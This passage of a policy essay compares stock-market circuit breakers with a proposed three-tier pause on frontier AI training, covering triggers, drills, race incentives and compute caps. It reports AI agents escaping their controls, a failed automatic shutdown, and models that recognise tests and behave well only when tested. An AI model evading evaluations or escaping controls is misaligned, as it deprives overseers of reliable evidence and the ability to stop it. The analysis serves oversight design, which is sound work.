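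Covering every developer is much harder than covering every exchange. The SEC can force all US exchanges to stop trading, but no body has that power over developers in rival countries. Cheaper training would also make an international agreement harder to enforce, because inspectors who watch only the largest computing centres could miss a dangerous run in a smaller one. For backslashN, Anthropic's compute figures suggest that such a run will soon be possible in a smaller centre, or may be already.

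Rehearsal is probably the easiest part of the market rule to copy, since it requires no agreed thresholds and no deal with rivals. In September 2026 OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when the company needed it. Regular unannounced drills on ordinary training jobs would have had a fair chance of exposing the fault earlier.

However, a drill shows whether a stop works, not whether its trigger is set at the right level. The SEC had the same concern when it considered the market rule in 2021. Developers could check a proposed trigger against their past models to see when it would have made them stop. A perplexity limit would do badly on this test because OpenAI's figures changed so little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

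### Would developers rush to beat a pause?

A magnet effect among AI developers could take two forms. If a pause stops runs in progress, a developer might rush to finish its run first, perhaps by skipping safety checks. If a bad test result triggers the pause, a developer might delay the test, run it badly or withhold the result. Stock circuit breakers avoid this second problem because traders can't delay or withhold the value of the S&P 500.

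The comparison that Bongaerts and colleagues made for investors also applies here. Hurrying pays if it costs less than the chance of a pause times the loss the pause would cause. As an invented example, suppose hurrying costs $30 million and there is a 25 percent chance of a pause before the run ends. If the pause would last two weeks and cost $20 million, the expected loss is $5 million and hurrying doesn't pay. If it would last six months and cost $400 million, the expected loss is $100 million and hurrying pays. This illustrates why a long pause at the top tier is more likely to cause a rush than a short pause at the first tier.

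There seems to be no documented case yet of a developer rushing a run or hiding a result to avoid a pause. The steep fall in OpenAI's losses began around February 2026, months before Pachocki proposed common limits in November, so a rush to beat those limits can't have caused it.

Developers do hold back information, though for other reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it didn't want confidential information to help its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. According to the Chinese technology site Jiqizhixin (2026), Anthropic's later loss curve revealed three unreleased internal models, and the November one scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. Outsiders looking only at public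 models would have misjudged how close the company was to any limit.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published their loss figures even though doing so did them some harm, which is mild evidence that they wouldn't keep such figures secret. But they published before the figures could stop their work, and they might act differently once a bad figure meant a six-month pause.

A rule could reduce both temptations. If a paused run could later resume where it left off, the developer would lose time but not the work already done. Fixed test dates would prevent developers from strategically delaying tests. Outside testers would also help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to host independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Hosting them would not by itself mean that their findings could trigger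 a pause.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A company with no stake in avoiding a halt sends the circuit breaker a new S&P 500 value every second. AI developers usually measure their own models, the results can take weeks to produce, and experts then argue about how to interpret them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the capabilities that matter most for speeding up AI research are also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

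Developers can also game the measures. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on normal text would be infinite and it would never cross the limit. An auditor would quickly notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Some models can also recognise tests, so a model could behave well only when being tested. Researchers at METR compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the test environment looks fake.

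The biggest difference is that more of the damage is reversible in markets. Prices can recover, and in 2010 the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of the flash crash. Once thieves have copied a model or a developer has published it for download, nobody can reliably get every copy back. A market regulator can therefore wait for clear evidence of trouble, and the 1997 halts show the harm in acting too early. With AI, acting too late could do far more harm, which is a reason to set triggers well short of the expected danger. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want a substantial safety margin, because capability tests are imprecise.

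### Testing a three-tier pause

The plan in this table is invented. It applies the market lessons as directly as possible, with tiers 0.08 apart.

| Tier | Trigger | What stops | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Log-perplexity of 0.70, or an agent escaping its controls | Training of that model and its use in building others | After 14 days, unless outside reviewers find a fault |
| 2 | Log-perplexity of 0.62 | All training of more capable models by that developer | After at least 60 days, when reviewers accept the evidence of safety |
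| 3 | Log-perplexity of 0.54 | The same work at every participating developer | When the governments involved agree |

At the pace OpenAI set in 2026, a developer that never stopped would take about six months to go from one tier to the next. If progress were twice as fast, it would take three months, which might not be enough time to improve the safeguards, so the spacing between tiers would need regular review.

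Perplexity measures a result of training, so better algorithms would not make these limits obsolete as quickly as they would a compute threshold. But reinforcement learning keeps improving, so a model at 0.70 in 2028 would probably be more capable than one at 0.70 in 2026. The plan needs a second trigger that counts these gains, measured from the last model that passed a full review.

The first tier gives developers little reason to rush, but the third could cause a race, because one company's model would trigger a pause of unknown length for everyone. The leader might not mind, since the pause would preserve its lead, but companies close behind would want to get as far as possible before it began. The third tier also fails if a strong developer in a rival country hasn't joined.

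Starting with the mildest measure is also a problem for an AI pause. Market rules can do this because little is lost if the measure proves too weak, but a thief who stole a model at the first tier could use it however they liked, whatever the later tiers required. Strong protection against theft should therefore be in place before the first tier, even if the longer pauses come later.

### One early stop or several tiers

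The main argument for a single, early stop is the risk of irreversible harm. If the tests are unreliable and progress is fast, developers could pass a dangerous level before anyone noticed. A single stop also avoids a series of thresholds that people could dispute or game. Larsen and colleagues think slowing AI progress is already clearly a good idea because alignment, security and society's readiness are inadequate, though they would accept a limited rule as a start.

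An early AI stop would come before the danger was visible, and markets have not tested anything like that. The closest warning comes from October 1997, when people lost patience with needless trading halts. Many people would also see an early AI stop as needless, even if it was right. It would be hard to decide when to end it, since there might be no specific fault to fix.

Tiers make a false alarm less disruptive, so it is easier to act on weak evidence. They also provide practice, as the first halts of March 2020 did for traders. A few two-week pauses could give AI developers similar practice before they needed a long one.

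Developers could also slow down without stopping. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a cap on the share of computing power that companies may use to make AI more capable. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by about a year. A cap is less abrupt than a halt, so it should cause less of a rush, but it depends on companies reporting honestly what their computers are doing. In a longer version of the plan, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest disclosures about every two weeks and argue that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent.

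The choice between tiers and a single early stop depends mostly on how much warning there will be before irreversible harm. OpenAI's two escapes in 2026 were the kind of warning that tiers need, because they led to pauses before doing great damage. But someone has to notice such warnings, and METR's finding on tests suggests that noticing them may become harder. If warnings become less reliable, the first tier should start earlier and last longer, until it is almost the same as a single early stop.
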